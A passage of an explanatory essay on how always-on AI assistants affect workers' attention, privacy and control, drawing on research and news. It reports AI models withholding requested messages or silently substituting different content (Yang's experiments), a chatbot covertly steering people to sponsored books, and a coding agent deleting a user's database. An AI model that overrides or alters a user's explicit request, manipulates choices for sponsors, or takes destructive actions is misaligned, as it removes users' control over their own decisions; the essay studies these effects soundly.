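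To find out what users thought at the time, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs up more often than average when the risk was moderate or severe. They may have liked being told what to do, or the AI may have been helpful in those conversations.

Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives later regretted it, writing things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Ratings were well below average where there were signs that people had judged or acted against their own values. But ratings stayed above average where people had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users still held the beliefs. Regret is therefore a useful warning only when people realise that something has gone wrong.

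The study probably undercounts actual harm, since it could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The risk ratings could be too high or too low. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. Mistaking even a few moderate cases for severe ones would noticeably change such low rates.

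Sharma and colleagues do not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, because someone can hand over a decision and still get a result that fits their values. The people in these conversations had usually asked for guidance, and someone who types "what should I do?" has at least noticed that there is a decision to make. If the designer approves the reply to the restaurant owner without wondering whether to keep him as a client, she never asks such a question, so a study of transcripts would have nothing to count.

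### The case that assistants free attention

Defenders of always-on assistants can argue that these tools give people more room to deliberate. If the assistant handles the invoice and the meetings, the designer can spend her morning on the museum competition. It can also point out things she would have missed. One writer in Bhat and colleagues' study said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. A worker in Lee and colleagues' survey said AI had helped them break down a complicated message to a colleague they did not know. Even Gumbo's botched podcast outline led one participant to spend hours on a topic they had been putting off.

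*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI that takes the initiative can make people think more. Seventy-nine medical and nursing students and recent graduates used three charts to write about how nurses had worked together in a simulated hospital ward. A reactive agent only answered students' questions. A proactive agent used the same AI model but took students through six prepared questions about the charts and gave feedback on their answers. It was instructed not to write the final paragraph for them.

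Conversations with the proactive agent connected observations from the charts more closely with general ideas that explained them, while conversations with the reactive agent were more about facts and procedure. The difference was large, but the analysis also included the agents' messages, which made up 310 of the 554, so some of the better reasoning was the proactive agent's. When students then wrote a similar piece without AI, which agent they had used made no significant difference.

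Jin and colleagues had expected the best kind of agent to depend on the student, since one that waits might leave students who know little about AI without enough support, while one that leads might get in the way of those who know more. They tested this directly and found no significant effect. A few students did find the proactive agent unnecessary, and one said that for the first question "it only confirmed what could be observed easily in the chart".

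The experiment still shows that an assistant can choose the subject without doing all the thinking. The proactive agent set almost the whole agenda, down to which chart to discuss next, but left students to work out their own answers. The designer's assistant went further by writing the reply and putting a price in it. If it had only asked how she wanted to handle the restaurant owner, she might have thought about dropping him.

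The evidence that assistants free up time for larger choices is weaker. In the sessions Bhat and colleagues analysed, people with AI took about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 20 of the 269 seconds the task took without it, or about 7.5%. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds, and they estimate that people spent at least 37 of those seconds evaluating them. An assistant that completes whole tasks should save much more time than one that suggests sentences for a short post. But the sales representative with a daily quota would probably have to use any time saved to make more sales.

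### How to tell freed attention from displaced thought

Both sides predict that the designer will spend less time thinking about invoices, so finding that she does would not tell us which side is right. A study would need to follow her whole week, including work that no message prompted her to do, to see whether she gives more thought to something else.

Researchers could randomly divide workers into three groups for several months. One group would have no assistant, the second would have an assistant that handled routine tasks, and the third would have the same assistant plus a morning briefing. If assistants free attention, both groups with an assistant should spend more time on long-term plans and consider more alternatives before big decisions than the group without one. If the briefing displaces thought, workers who receive it should do less of both than workers who have the assistant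 alone.

The researchers could also shuffle the items in the briefing. If people's views of what matters most followed the random order, the briefing's order would be determining their priorities. If they regularly skipped to a later item because they thought it mattered more, they would still be deciding for themselves.

Researchers could ask people at the start what they hope to do over the next few months, then go through their calendars with them at the end, much as Bhat and colleagues replayed the writing sessions. Asking only whether people like the briefing would not be enough, since the users in Sharma and colleagues' study often approved of conversations that put their judgement at risk. Suppose the designer said in January that she wanted to enter the museum competition, and the March deadline passed without an entry. She may have deliberated and changed her mind because she was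 too busy. But if she never got round to deciding, because every morning began with a list of other things, the briefing may well have displaced the thought.

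## What being observed does to people at work

If the designer's assistant had watched her screen as well as her email, it might have seen her open the museum competition's web page and mentioned the deadline. An assistant can often help more when it sees more of a person's work. But people may work differently when they know they are being recorded, and the recording also captures other people's words.

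### Who can read the record

In monitoring for the user, the record serves only the person it describes. For example, a designer's assistant reads her email to remind her about invoices, and nobody else sees the record. In monitoring of the user, an employer or the assistant's vendor can read it too. Monitoring of bystanders covers people who deal with the user. When a restaurant owner emails the designer, her assistant reads his messages, although he never agreed to this and gets nothing from it.

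An assistant that reads the designer's emails to help her can become a way for others to monitor her, even if it reads exactly the same emails. If she joins an agency that pays for her assistant, her contract may allow a manager to read its activity log. If she leaves on a setting that shares her data to improve the product, the vendor's staff may see some of it. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) gives the example of a smartwatch that fails to count a bike ride. Someone who wears the watch to meet their own exercise goal can ignore the mistake, but someone who needs the reading for an insurance discount can't.

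A change of ownership can have a similar effect. Rewind, a Mac program made by Limitless, recorded its user's screen and kept the recordings on the computer. When Meta bought Limitless in December 2025, Limitless stopped Rewind's recording and asked owners of its wearable recorder to accept new privacy terms. Customers who had chosen a small start-up now had to decide whether they trusted Meta.

Workers' records can also reach companies other than their employer. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes an investigation by three American universities, which found that some common workplace monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it.

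### What employer monitoring does

Nearly all the research on being observed at work is about monitoring by employers. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 63 studies. It measures how strongly monitoring correlates with four outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

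| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Likely range (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and they did not perform better. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11, which means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects could seriously harm someone monitored for hours a day over many years, but the studies they combined do not show this.

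The average for performance may hide opposing effects. *The Invisible Eye* reports field research in which call-centre employees handled calls better when electronic assessments were more frequent. But Siegel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people concentrate on the monitored parts of their work and neglect the rest. Bussewitz interviewed a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments, then told her to spend less time with patients. Shorter appointments could improve her figures even if her patients got worse care.

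Observation can also discourage people from trying better ways of working. In an experiment published in 2012, Ethan Bernstein tested this at a mobile phone factory in China. Curtains around four production lines hid the workers from their managers, and output on those lines rose by 10–15%. Workers had already found faster methods but tended to conceal them when managers were watching, partly to avoid explaining them.

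The link between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratories. This may be because a student monitored for an hour in a laboratory has much less to lose than an employee. But most of the workplace studies did not assign monitoring at random, so part of the link may exist because employers monitor jobs that are already stressful.

In the meta-analysis, monitoring was clearly linked to stress when the system gave people feedback (0.27) but not when it gave none (−0.02). This looks especially bad for an assistant that comments on a person's work all day, but the difference may have little to do with feedback. All 11 groups without feedback were in laboratory studies, while three of the four groups with feedback were in real workplaces.

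### Watched by software or by a person

Schlund and Zitek compared surveillance by an algorithm with surveillance by a person. In one experiment, 117 people, mostly students, met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park. The researchers told them that either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring how many ideas they had. The "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, everyone got a message saying they were not producing enough ideas, regardless of how many they had produced.

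Participants then worked alone for five minutes. Those who thought an AI was watching came up with 6.2 ideas on average, compared with 7.7 for those who thought a person was. The AI group also rated their autonomy lower, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 4.6, and only that group criticised the monitoring when asked for comments. An earlier version of the experiment found a similar gap in the number of ideas.

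Schlund and Zitek think people feel more constrained by an algorithm because they expect it to ignore context. They quote a student whose exams were monitored by software: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." Feeling constrained may well explain the complaints, but it does not explain why people monitored by an algorithm came up with fewer ideas, since those who felt less autonomous did not produce fewer than others. Perhaps criticism from software is less motivating than criticism from a person.

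In another experiment, 814 people imagined selling products by phone while an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls. The researchers also varied whether the analysis was meant to evaluate the employee or to give them feedback to help them develop. The table shows how much autonomy participants expected to feel, out of 7.

| Purpose of the monitoring | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
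| Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Development | 3.18 | 3.03 |

When the purpose of the observation was development, the algorithm's disadvantage disappeared and people felt more autonomous overall, though their ratings were still below the middle of the scale. None of these experiments included an unobserved group, so they cannot show how much autonomy people lose by being watched at all.

### An assistant the worker chose

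Unlike most people in this research, the designer chose her assistant, and nobody uses its record to judge her. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies of monitoring meant to benefit the worker to say how such monitoring affects stress or satisfaction.

*The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of digitally managed work, argues that the harm depends on whether people experience a system as controlling or as supporting their autonomy. The imagined sales job fits this view, but a survey of more than 360 blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations does not (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025, *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*). Workers who were monitored more were also more stressed. The link was no weaker where workers believed the monitoring was meant to support them, where supervisors consulted them, or where they had an influential works council, an elected body that represents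 employees.

The survey could have missed a modest benefit. Employees may also reasonably doubt that a supportive purpose will last, because their employer can later use the record for something else. Openness may still improve how people feel about monitoring. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more transparently and less invasively.

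The findings on stress therefore probably also apply to an assistant that an employer supplies and can inspect. An employee whose company switches on Dots for everyone has not chosen it, whereas the designer chose hers. There is much less reason to expect the designer to feel stressed or to resist if only she can read the record.

The tendency to concentrate on monitored work could carry over even then, because it does not require a boss. The designer's morning briefing lists unanswered emails but leaves out the sketchbook on her desk. She may start to answer emails faster and sketch less because the assistant tracks only the emails.

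### Meta records its staff

Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI) monitored employees without giving them an assistant in return. In April 2026 the company told staff that it would install software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the stated purpose was to train AI agents to use computers as people do, for example by choosing from dropdown menus. Meta said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for any other purpose.

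Employees had reason to suspect that the agents would do more than choose from menus. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. The company was also preparing to cut as much as 20% of its workforce.

Staff could not opt out at first. The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* objected to the lack of consent and to executives being offered an opt-out, and said that Meta had not produced a completed privacy review when asked. In May, employees found leaflets in meeting rooms and restrooms that called MCI an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (The Next Web, 2026). Meta then let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions, but did not say who would qualify (memo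 described in The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*). More than 1,800 employees eventually signed the petition.

MCI also recorded bystanders. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May that the software covered more than 200 apps and websites and would capture emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to US staff. Meta had notified those colleagues, but they could hardly stop writing to the people they worked with. The company also told employees that it could not look up or delete one person's data, because it separated the data from identifying details. This may protect people from a curious manager, but it also means they cannot have their messages removed.

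One employee used Claude to analyse MCI's log files and concluded that the data could support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate". If she was right, the records would help build something much closer to an always-on assistant, which has to determine what to do next as well as where to click.

In June a Meta engineer found that anyone at the company could open databases of the recordings. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, and paused the programme while it investigated, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. The exposed material included private conversations, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). MCI was still suspended in mid-September,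 and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

A petition is evidence of what the objectors thought, but not of how being recorded changed anyone's work. MCI also gave employees no help that might have made up for the intrusion. The leak is more relevant to the designer, because an assistant's record would be just as exposed if someone set its access permissions wrongly.

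### What less observation costs

The designer could protect her privacy by connecting fewer apps, but the assistant would then predict her needs less well. Suppose clients approve 400 of her jobs over several years, and she bills through her bookkeeping app. By the Friday after each approval, she has billed 300 of the jobs and forgotten 50. For the other 50, she has agreed with the client to bill later, 40 times by text message and ten by phone.

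If a needed reminder is worth 3 units and a needless one −2, as before, the assistant should speak up when it estimates a more than 40% chance that she has forgotten.

| What the assistant can read | Needed reminders | Needless reminders | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email and bookkeeping | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Email, bookkeeping and texts | 50 | 10 | 130 |

With email alone, the assistant cannot tell which jobs she has billed. The chance that she has forgotten to bill any given job is 50 in 400, or 12.5%, so the assistant stays silent. The bookkeeping app narrows the list to 100 unbilled jobs, half of them forgotten, and the assistant reminds her about them all. Her texts let it rule out another 40.

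If she disconnects her texts from the assistant, she gets five times as many needless reminders. Leaving them connected spares her 40 interruptions over several years, but it lets the assistant read everything her clients and friends send her. To prevent the remaining ten, it would have to listen to her phone calls. Connecting the bookkeeping app is much easier to justify, because it makes the assistant useful while revealing little about anyone's private life.

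These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured how quickly a commercial assistant gets worse as people disconnect its data sources. More observation may not always help much. In separate tests, Gumbo's statements about its users were barely more accurate when it inferred them from screenshots than from emails.

### Keeping the record on the user's computer

Defenders of always-on assistants can reply that the designer can have both privacy and good predictions. If the software runs on her own computer and only she can open its record, it can read her texts without showing them to a vendor or an employer. Muse and Dots instead run in the cloud. Microsoft's Recall is the best-known attempt to keep such a record on the user's own computer.

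Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new class of Windows computers. The feature would take a screenshot every few seconds and make the screenshots searchable, so that the designer could find a typeface she had seen last week by describing it. Recall was more like an always-on assistant's memory than a full assistant. Microsoft planned to store the screenshots on the user's computer and turn Recall on by default.

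Storing Recall's data on the user's own computer did not satisfy critics. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont showed that an early version kept the text from the screenshots in an ordinary database, which malicious software on the computer could copy. Others warned that Recall would store passwords and bank details, and that an abusive partner with access to the computer could look through months of someone's activity.

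In June 2024 Microsoft announced that users would have to switch Recall on themselves, and then postponed the launch. The redesigned version, released in April 2025, encrypts the screenshots, checks the user's identity before showing them, and tries to leave out passwords and card numbers. An employer can block Recall on company computers but cannot start the recording for an employee. Recall was still optional in January 2026, when Windows Central reported that Microsoft privately regarded it as a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to rework the idea.

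The redesign addressed many of the objections about who could access the record. A mistake with permissions on a company's servers, like the one at Meta, cannot expose screenshots that never leave the user's computer. The redesign did less for bystanders, whose messages Recall can store as soon as they appear on the screen. For this reason, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows version by default in May 2025, but people who send ordinary emails have no such protection.

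People may also censor themselves even if nobody is likely to read the record. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them is legal and very unlikely to get anyone into trouble. A private record on a laptop is much less threatening than a government programme, but the designer might still stop writing frank notes about a difficult client if she thinks a thief, a court or a future employer could one day see them.

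An employer who cannot open the record can ask the employee to open it. Suppose that five colleagues have private records showing 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 hours of focused work a day. If nobody shares, their manager can only assume that each person does the average of 5 hours. The person with 7 hours gains by sharing, and the average for the other four then falls to 4.5. This gives the person with 6 hours a reason to share, and so on until only the person with 3 hours is left. The manager can learn nearly as much from that person's refusal as from the record. The legal scholar Scott Peppet called this process "unraveling" in 2011. It can happen without an order from the manager, as long as the record is believable and easy to share.

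Microsoft already lets Recall users in Europe export their screenshots to other apps and websites. A record that could not leave the computer would protect people better from this kind of pressure, but the designer could not take it with her if she switched to another company's assistant.

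## Who controls the work

Control over a piece of work has at least five parts: choosing the goal, setting priorities, carrying out the steps, judging the quality of the result, and being able to reverse it or leave the arrangement. For example, a designer's goal might be a steady income from work she enjoys. She sets priorities when she decides which client to answer first, and judges quality when she reads the answer before it goes out.

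People can give up control over one part of their work and keep control over the rest. They usually have an assistant so that they can delegate the steps, and a designer who does this can still have full say over what the work is for.

People can easily lose the power to undo an action, because they don't need it until something has gone wrong. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the database of a company founder, who found out only afterwards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 documented incidents. They conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent does before a person is next involved, as well as on the underlying model. The designer can still correct a wrong invoice if her assistant only drafts it, but she has to apologise to the client if the assistant sends it.

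### Approving every action

Suppose the designer wants to move from logos into packaging. She has time for four new jobs this month and would like two of each. Ten enquiries have come in, six for logos and four for packaging, all from decent clients at fair prices. Her assistant drafts replies one at a time, starting with the logos because they look most like jobs she has taken before. She reads each draft carefully and approves the first four, which fills her month with logos.

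She considered each of the four jobs before approving it, and each was worth taking, but she never chose which four of the ten she wanted most. She could have turned down a good logo job to leave room for packaging, but only if she had known that packaging enquiries were waiting.

If the assistant had listed all ten enquiries and asked her to pick four, she would have had more control with one approval step than she had with four. Counting approvals is therefore a poor way to measure a person's control over the work.

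### The preference loop

The assistant put logos first because of its user model, so the designer's past choices helped to fill her month. Her new choices then go into the model too. Suppose that, left alone, she would choose a logo job over a packaging job half the time. The assistant always proposes the logo. She accepts 80% of its proposals, and the other 20% of the time she ignores it and chooses freely. The share of logo jobs is now

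0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

She chooses logos 90% of the time, and the user model records a strong preference that she does not have.

Now suppose she tires of logos and, left alone, would choose them only 20% of the time. If the assistant keeps proposing logos, she still chooses them 84% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84). Her preference for logos has fallen by 30 percentage points but her recorded use of them by only six, so an assistant that learns from her behaviour would barely detect the change. It could track her preference better by learning only from the occasions when she ignored its proposal, but it would then have a fifth as much data.

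The loop does little harm if she picks logos half the time because she has no preference, but it matters if she wants a mix, perhaps to build a packaging portfolio. It also stops at 90% unless she starts accepting more proposals or comes to like logos more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the second possibility, in which what people see can change their interests and so influence what they choose next, although this does not always escalate. Repeated choices may therefore reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure, or both.

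*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop in language models, which learn from human preferences that their own output has influenced. The paper argues that personalising a model only replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user.

An assistant's model of its user may be based partly on data that didn't come from that user. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a proactive assistant that first learns from conversations with simulated people, then adapts to its real user from their feedback. This spares the user a long period of bad guesses. But if a freelance designer accepts most of the assistant's suggestions, the simulated people's habits could influence which jobs she takes.

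### When history overrides a new instruction

The designer could tell her assistant that she now wants packaging work. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested whether AI models follow such a change of direction. In one experiment, published in October, six models each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. In two versions, the conversation settled on keeping Alex out. The executive then asked, without giving a reason, for an email offering Alex the job back. In a third version, the conversation favoured Alex's return, and the executive asked for an announcement ruling it out.

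GPT-5.5 wrote the requested message in all 45 of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only four. The other models fell in between. Five of the six models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation and wrote all 130 messages, so the earlier conversation explains why some runs produced no message.

Claude usually held the message back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider, and seldom refused outright. A good human secretary might do the same when a boss suddenly reverses a major decision. Changing the message without being asked is harder to defend. Of the 197 messages the models did write, 36% contained unrequested changes, most often an apology or a more conciliatory tone.

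In a second scenario, a founder talked through taking a company public, decided against it, and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. It withheld the email in 45, and in the other 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

Yang then tested what people do when an assistant behaves in these ways. In an imaginary investment scenario, 360 people backed a start-up and worked with an AI on a letter recommending it to other investors. After a leading investor pulled out most of their money, all the participants chose to withdraw and asked the AI for a cancellation letter. The AI's replies followed a script that Yang varied at random.

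| What the AI did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | – | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's earlier reasons | 47% | – | 53% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55% | – | 45% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view | 61% | – | 39% |
| Openly resisted | 60% | – | 40% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 12% | 75% | 13% |

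Three-quarters of the people who received the wrong letter, which asked for a suspension instead of a cancellation, sent it. They felt no more questioned or pressured than people whose AI had done as they asked. Of the 45 who sent the wrong letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but Yang asked only after they had sent the letter. They may have changed their minds before sending it, or afterwards to match what they had done.

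Many participants were not firmly committed to cancelling. Even when the AI wrote the letter they had asked for, 43% said at the end that they would rather suspend. People with their own money at stake would probably read more carefully. They could also edit the letter themselves, whereas the participants could only send it, ask for changes or hold it back.

Citing a person's earlier reasons had no detectably different effect from simply questioning the decision. The experiment therefore shows how easily people approve an altered letter, whatever led the AI to alter it. The evidence that history leads models to resist or alter a request comes from the earlier tests, which used long conversations. Yang says that memories stored over months could plausibly have the same effect, but that this hasn't been tested. Newer models may also behave differently.

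### What the vendor can influence

The company that makes the assistant chooses its defaults, such as how often it interrupts and which invoicing service it suggests. The designer may be able to change these settings, but only if she knows they exist.

Vendors can also earn money from companies that want to sell to the user. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google includes adverts in its AI-written search summaries, and OpenAI has tested them below ChatGPT's answers for some users on its cheaper plans. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of adverts and that advertisers will not influence its answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI introduced adverts in February 2026, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. These adverts appear in chat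 and search, so they are not evidence that any always-on assistant favours sponsors.

An assistant could promote sponsors' products far more effectively than an advert does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book to receive. When a search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, 22% of people picked one, about the share expected by chance. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 27% did, which was not significantly more. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61%.

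Labelling the sponsored books and warning people in advance lowered the share of people who chose one only to 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 41% still chose a sponsored book, and only 15% reported noticing any bias.

People who had been persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. They had lost some control over the choice, but they hadn't necessarily ended up with a book they liked less. If the choice were a contract or an accounting system, the designer would have more to lose.

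A vendor might also influence a decision through the questions its assistant asks. If the assistant asks the designer whether she wants fast payment but not whether she minds high fees, an expensive payment service will look like the natural choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with a simulated shopping agent but has no evidence from real shoppers.

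Users have some control over whether an assistant favours sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding an instruction of about two dozen words to a request removed this bias in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products. But users have to suspect a problem before adding the instruction, and when an assistant acts without being asked, there is no request to add it to. A standing instruction might work if the vendor allows one.

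Vendors also have a reason to limit how much they promote sponsors. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey in which some users said they would be less willing to use personalised features if an assistant carried adverts. An always-on assistant needs users' personal information to be useful, and a vendor that promotes sponsors too heavily could lose access to it.

How far a vendor can go depends partly on how hard it is for users to leave. Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $50 a month less to the designer during the three months it took to learn about her clients, and $10 a month more after that. She would lose $150 by switching and need another 15 months to make it back, so she might sensibly stay with the worse product. If she could take her user model with her and the rival needed only one month to learn, she would break even six months after switching.

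### What the employer comes to expect

An employee can keep the right to work without an assistant but become unable to keep up without one. Suppose the designer joins an agency, where she spends five hours a day answering 20 client emails, at 15 minutes each. With an assistant's drafts, each email takes three minutes, so she finishes in an hour. Her manager sees the four spare hours and gives her 100 emails a day, which would take 25 hours without the assistant.

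She again spends five hours on email, but without the assistant it would now take her 25. Nobody has ordered her to use the assistant. When she had 20 emails, she could write the delicate ones herself and still finish early. Now every email she writes herself adds 12 minutes to a full day.

Expectations about availability can change in the same way. If the assistant has a reply ready at eleven at night, a client or manager may wonder why the employee waited until morning to send it. The outcome depends on who gets the saved time. If the employee can keep the four hours the assistant saves her, she gains control over half her workday.

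There is little direct evidence about this pressure. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) include it in a map of workplace risks in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, published in August. They suggest three possibilities, which they have not observed: AI-generated targets could change how managers judge workers, clinical staff might feel pressure to follow automated scores, and AI management systems could shift bargaining power towards employers.

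To build the map, La Malfa and colleagues took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. They gave each task to a language model, GPT-4o mini, along with a description of how agents, goals, workplaces and people might interact badly. The model wrote up to five risk scenarios per task, 8,356 in all, and labelled each by its severity and by whether the agent supported or replaced a worker.

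About 31% of the scenarios involve an agent misreading something, giving bad advice or doing the wrong thing. Another 21% involve workers losing skills or the habit of checking, and in 97% of these the agent supports a worker instead of replacing one. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that keeping a person involved is not inherently safe. That may be true, but the 97% adds little support, because a worker whom the agent has fully replaced no longer does any of the task and so can't do it worse.

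The paper warns that its percentages are not incident rates. The model produced about four scenarios per task regardless of how often the problem would happen, if ever, and its instructions mentioned over-reliance as a risk. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios from their own occupations and found them plausible, at 4.03 out of 5 on average, but a plausible scenario can still be very rare.

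The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected are real, but they don't show how common such incidents are either, because the databases contain only publicly reported cases. Gradual changes are especially likely to be missing, since an employee who slowly loses her say over priorities has no single event to report.

### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, including work, travel and health. Each person was given one randomly chosen task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

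Travel and communication scored highest, at 2.40 and 2.37. Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, and mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Communication included drafting emails and scheduling appointments, which always-on assistants already do. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 25% of their answers about communication. Across all areas, they chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16%.

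Wheeler and colleagues call the common preference "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but people keep authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers distinguish how much of a task the AI carries out from how closely the person stays involved, how far the AI leads, and who has the final say. A person could therefore hand most of a task to the AI and still have the final say.

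The written answers support this less clearly than the summary suggests. About 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, 66% asked for help or collaboration, and some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted, since they were asked how the AI should do the task, not who should make the final decision. People who wanted no AI help with a task were not asked the question.

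The survey also listed every task in advance, so its results are little evidence of whether people want to keep deciding what needs doing. The paper opens with a fictional woman, Maya, who approves four things with a tap, including a reply to her landlord and a cheaper flight. She hesitates only when the agent offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust her medication and negotiate her pay. She keeps control over those decisions, but the agent chose which seven tasks to raise.

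### How it looks to colleagues

An assistant that takes the initiative can also change who seems to be in charge. In the video study by Ghosh and colleagues, half the participants imagined leading the meeting and half imagined being a team member. The table shows the ratings from the leader's perspective.

| AI in the meeting | Leader's autonomy (1–5) | Leader's confidence in own ability (1–7) | AI seemed like a superior (1–7) |
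|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, waits for a question | 3.76 | 4.55 | 1.56 |
| Weak, speaks unasked | 3.73 | 3.87 | 2.12 |
| Competent, waits for a question | 3.71 | 5.79 | 2.28 |
| Competent, speaks unasked | 2.44 | 4.21 | 5.20 |

The leader's autonomy dropped only when the AI was both competent and proactive. People who imagined being team members saw almost the same drop. A competent AI made people in the leader's position feel better about the situation, but team members viewed the leader's situation less positively. One team member said the leader "doesn't seem to have many ideas or solutions himself".

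The script probably exaggerates the effect of initiative, because the competent, proactive AI kept interrupting the leader and finishing his sentences. People would resent that from a human colleague too. A private morning briefing would not embarrass a leader in front of their team, and might make them look well prepared.

### When an assistant gives workers more control

Many workers already have little control over their work. A junior designer at an agency may have to ask an account manager which clients are waiting, ask a finance clerk to raise an invoice, and ask a senior colleague how to word a contract. An assistant that can read the records these colleagues use and draft the same documents would let her start all three tasks herself. Seeing the whole list of work would also make it easier for her to question her manager's priorities.

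The ratings for the competent AI that waited to be asked give this argument some support. The leader's confidence was highest with that AI, and autonomy was about as high as with a weak one. But the leader decided when to ask, so the result favours capable help on request more than anticipatory help.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Hemmer and colleagues that people felt more capable and more satisfied when an AI selected which tasks to pass to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. Since the AI was allocating the work, feeling capable is weak evidence of being in control.

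An assistant can also help people keep to their own goals. In one of the public reports Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant put the earlier instruction ahead of the new one because the programmer had asked for that in advance.

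Removing routine work has more mixed effects. Ghosh and colleagues describe Waardenburg's 2024 study of an organisation that automated its simple customer-service tasks. Employees found more meaning in the emotional support that now made up a larger part of their job, but they missed the easy tasks that had given them a rest.

The junior designer's gain also depends on who sets up the assistant. If the agency lets it show her only the tasks assigned to her, the account manager still controls what she sees. If the assistant shows her everything, she depends less on the account manager and more on a software company, which she can't argue with but which doesn't influence her next promotion.

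## Whether these effects amount to a loss of autonomy

The designer can give up control over part of her work and stay autonomous. If she lets a colleague choose the typeface for a menu because she trusts his eye, he controls the typeface, but she gave him that control for her own reason. Autonomy requires that a person's goals and reasons be her own, and it is hard to say what makes them so.

The claim that the designer has lost autonomy can also be limited to her work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes being an autonomous person from being autonomous in one part of life, and gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be autonomous in everything except their smoking. An assistant that sorts the designer's email will hardly stop her from running her own life, but it could leave her with less control over her work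 than she had before.

### What makes a motive one's own

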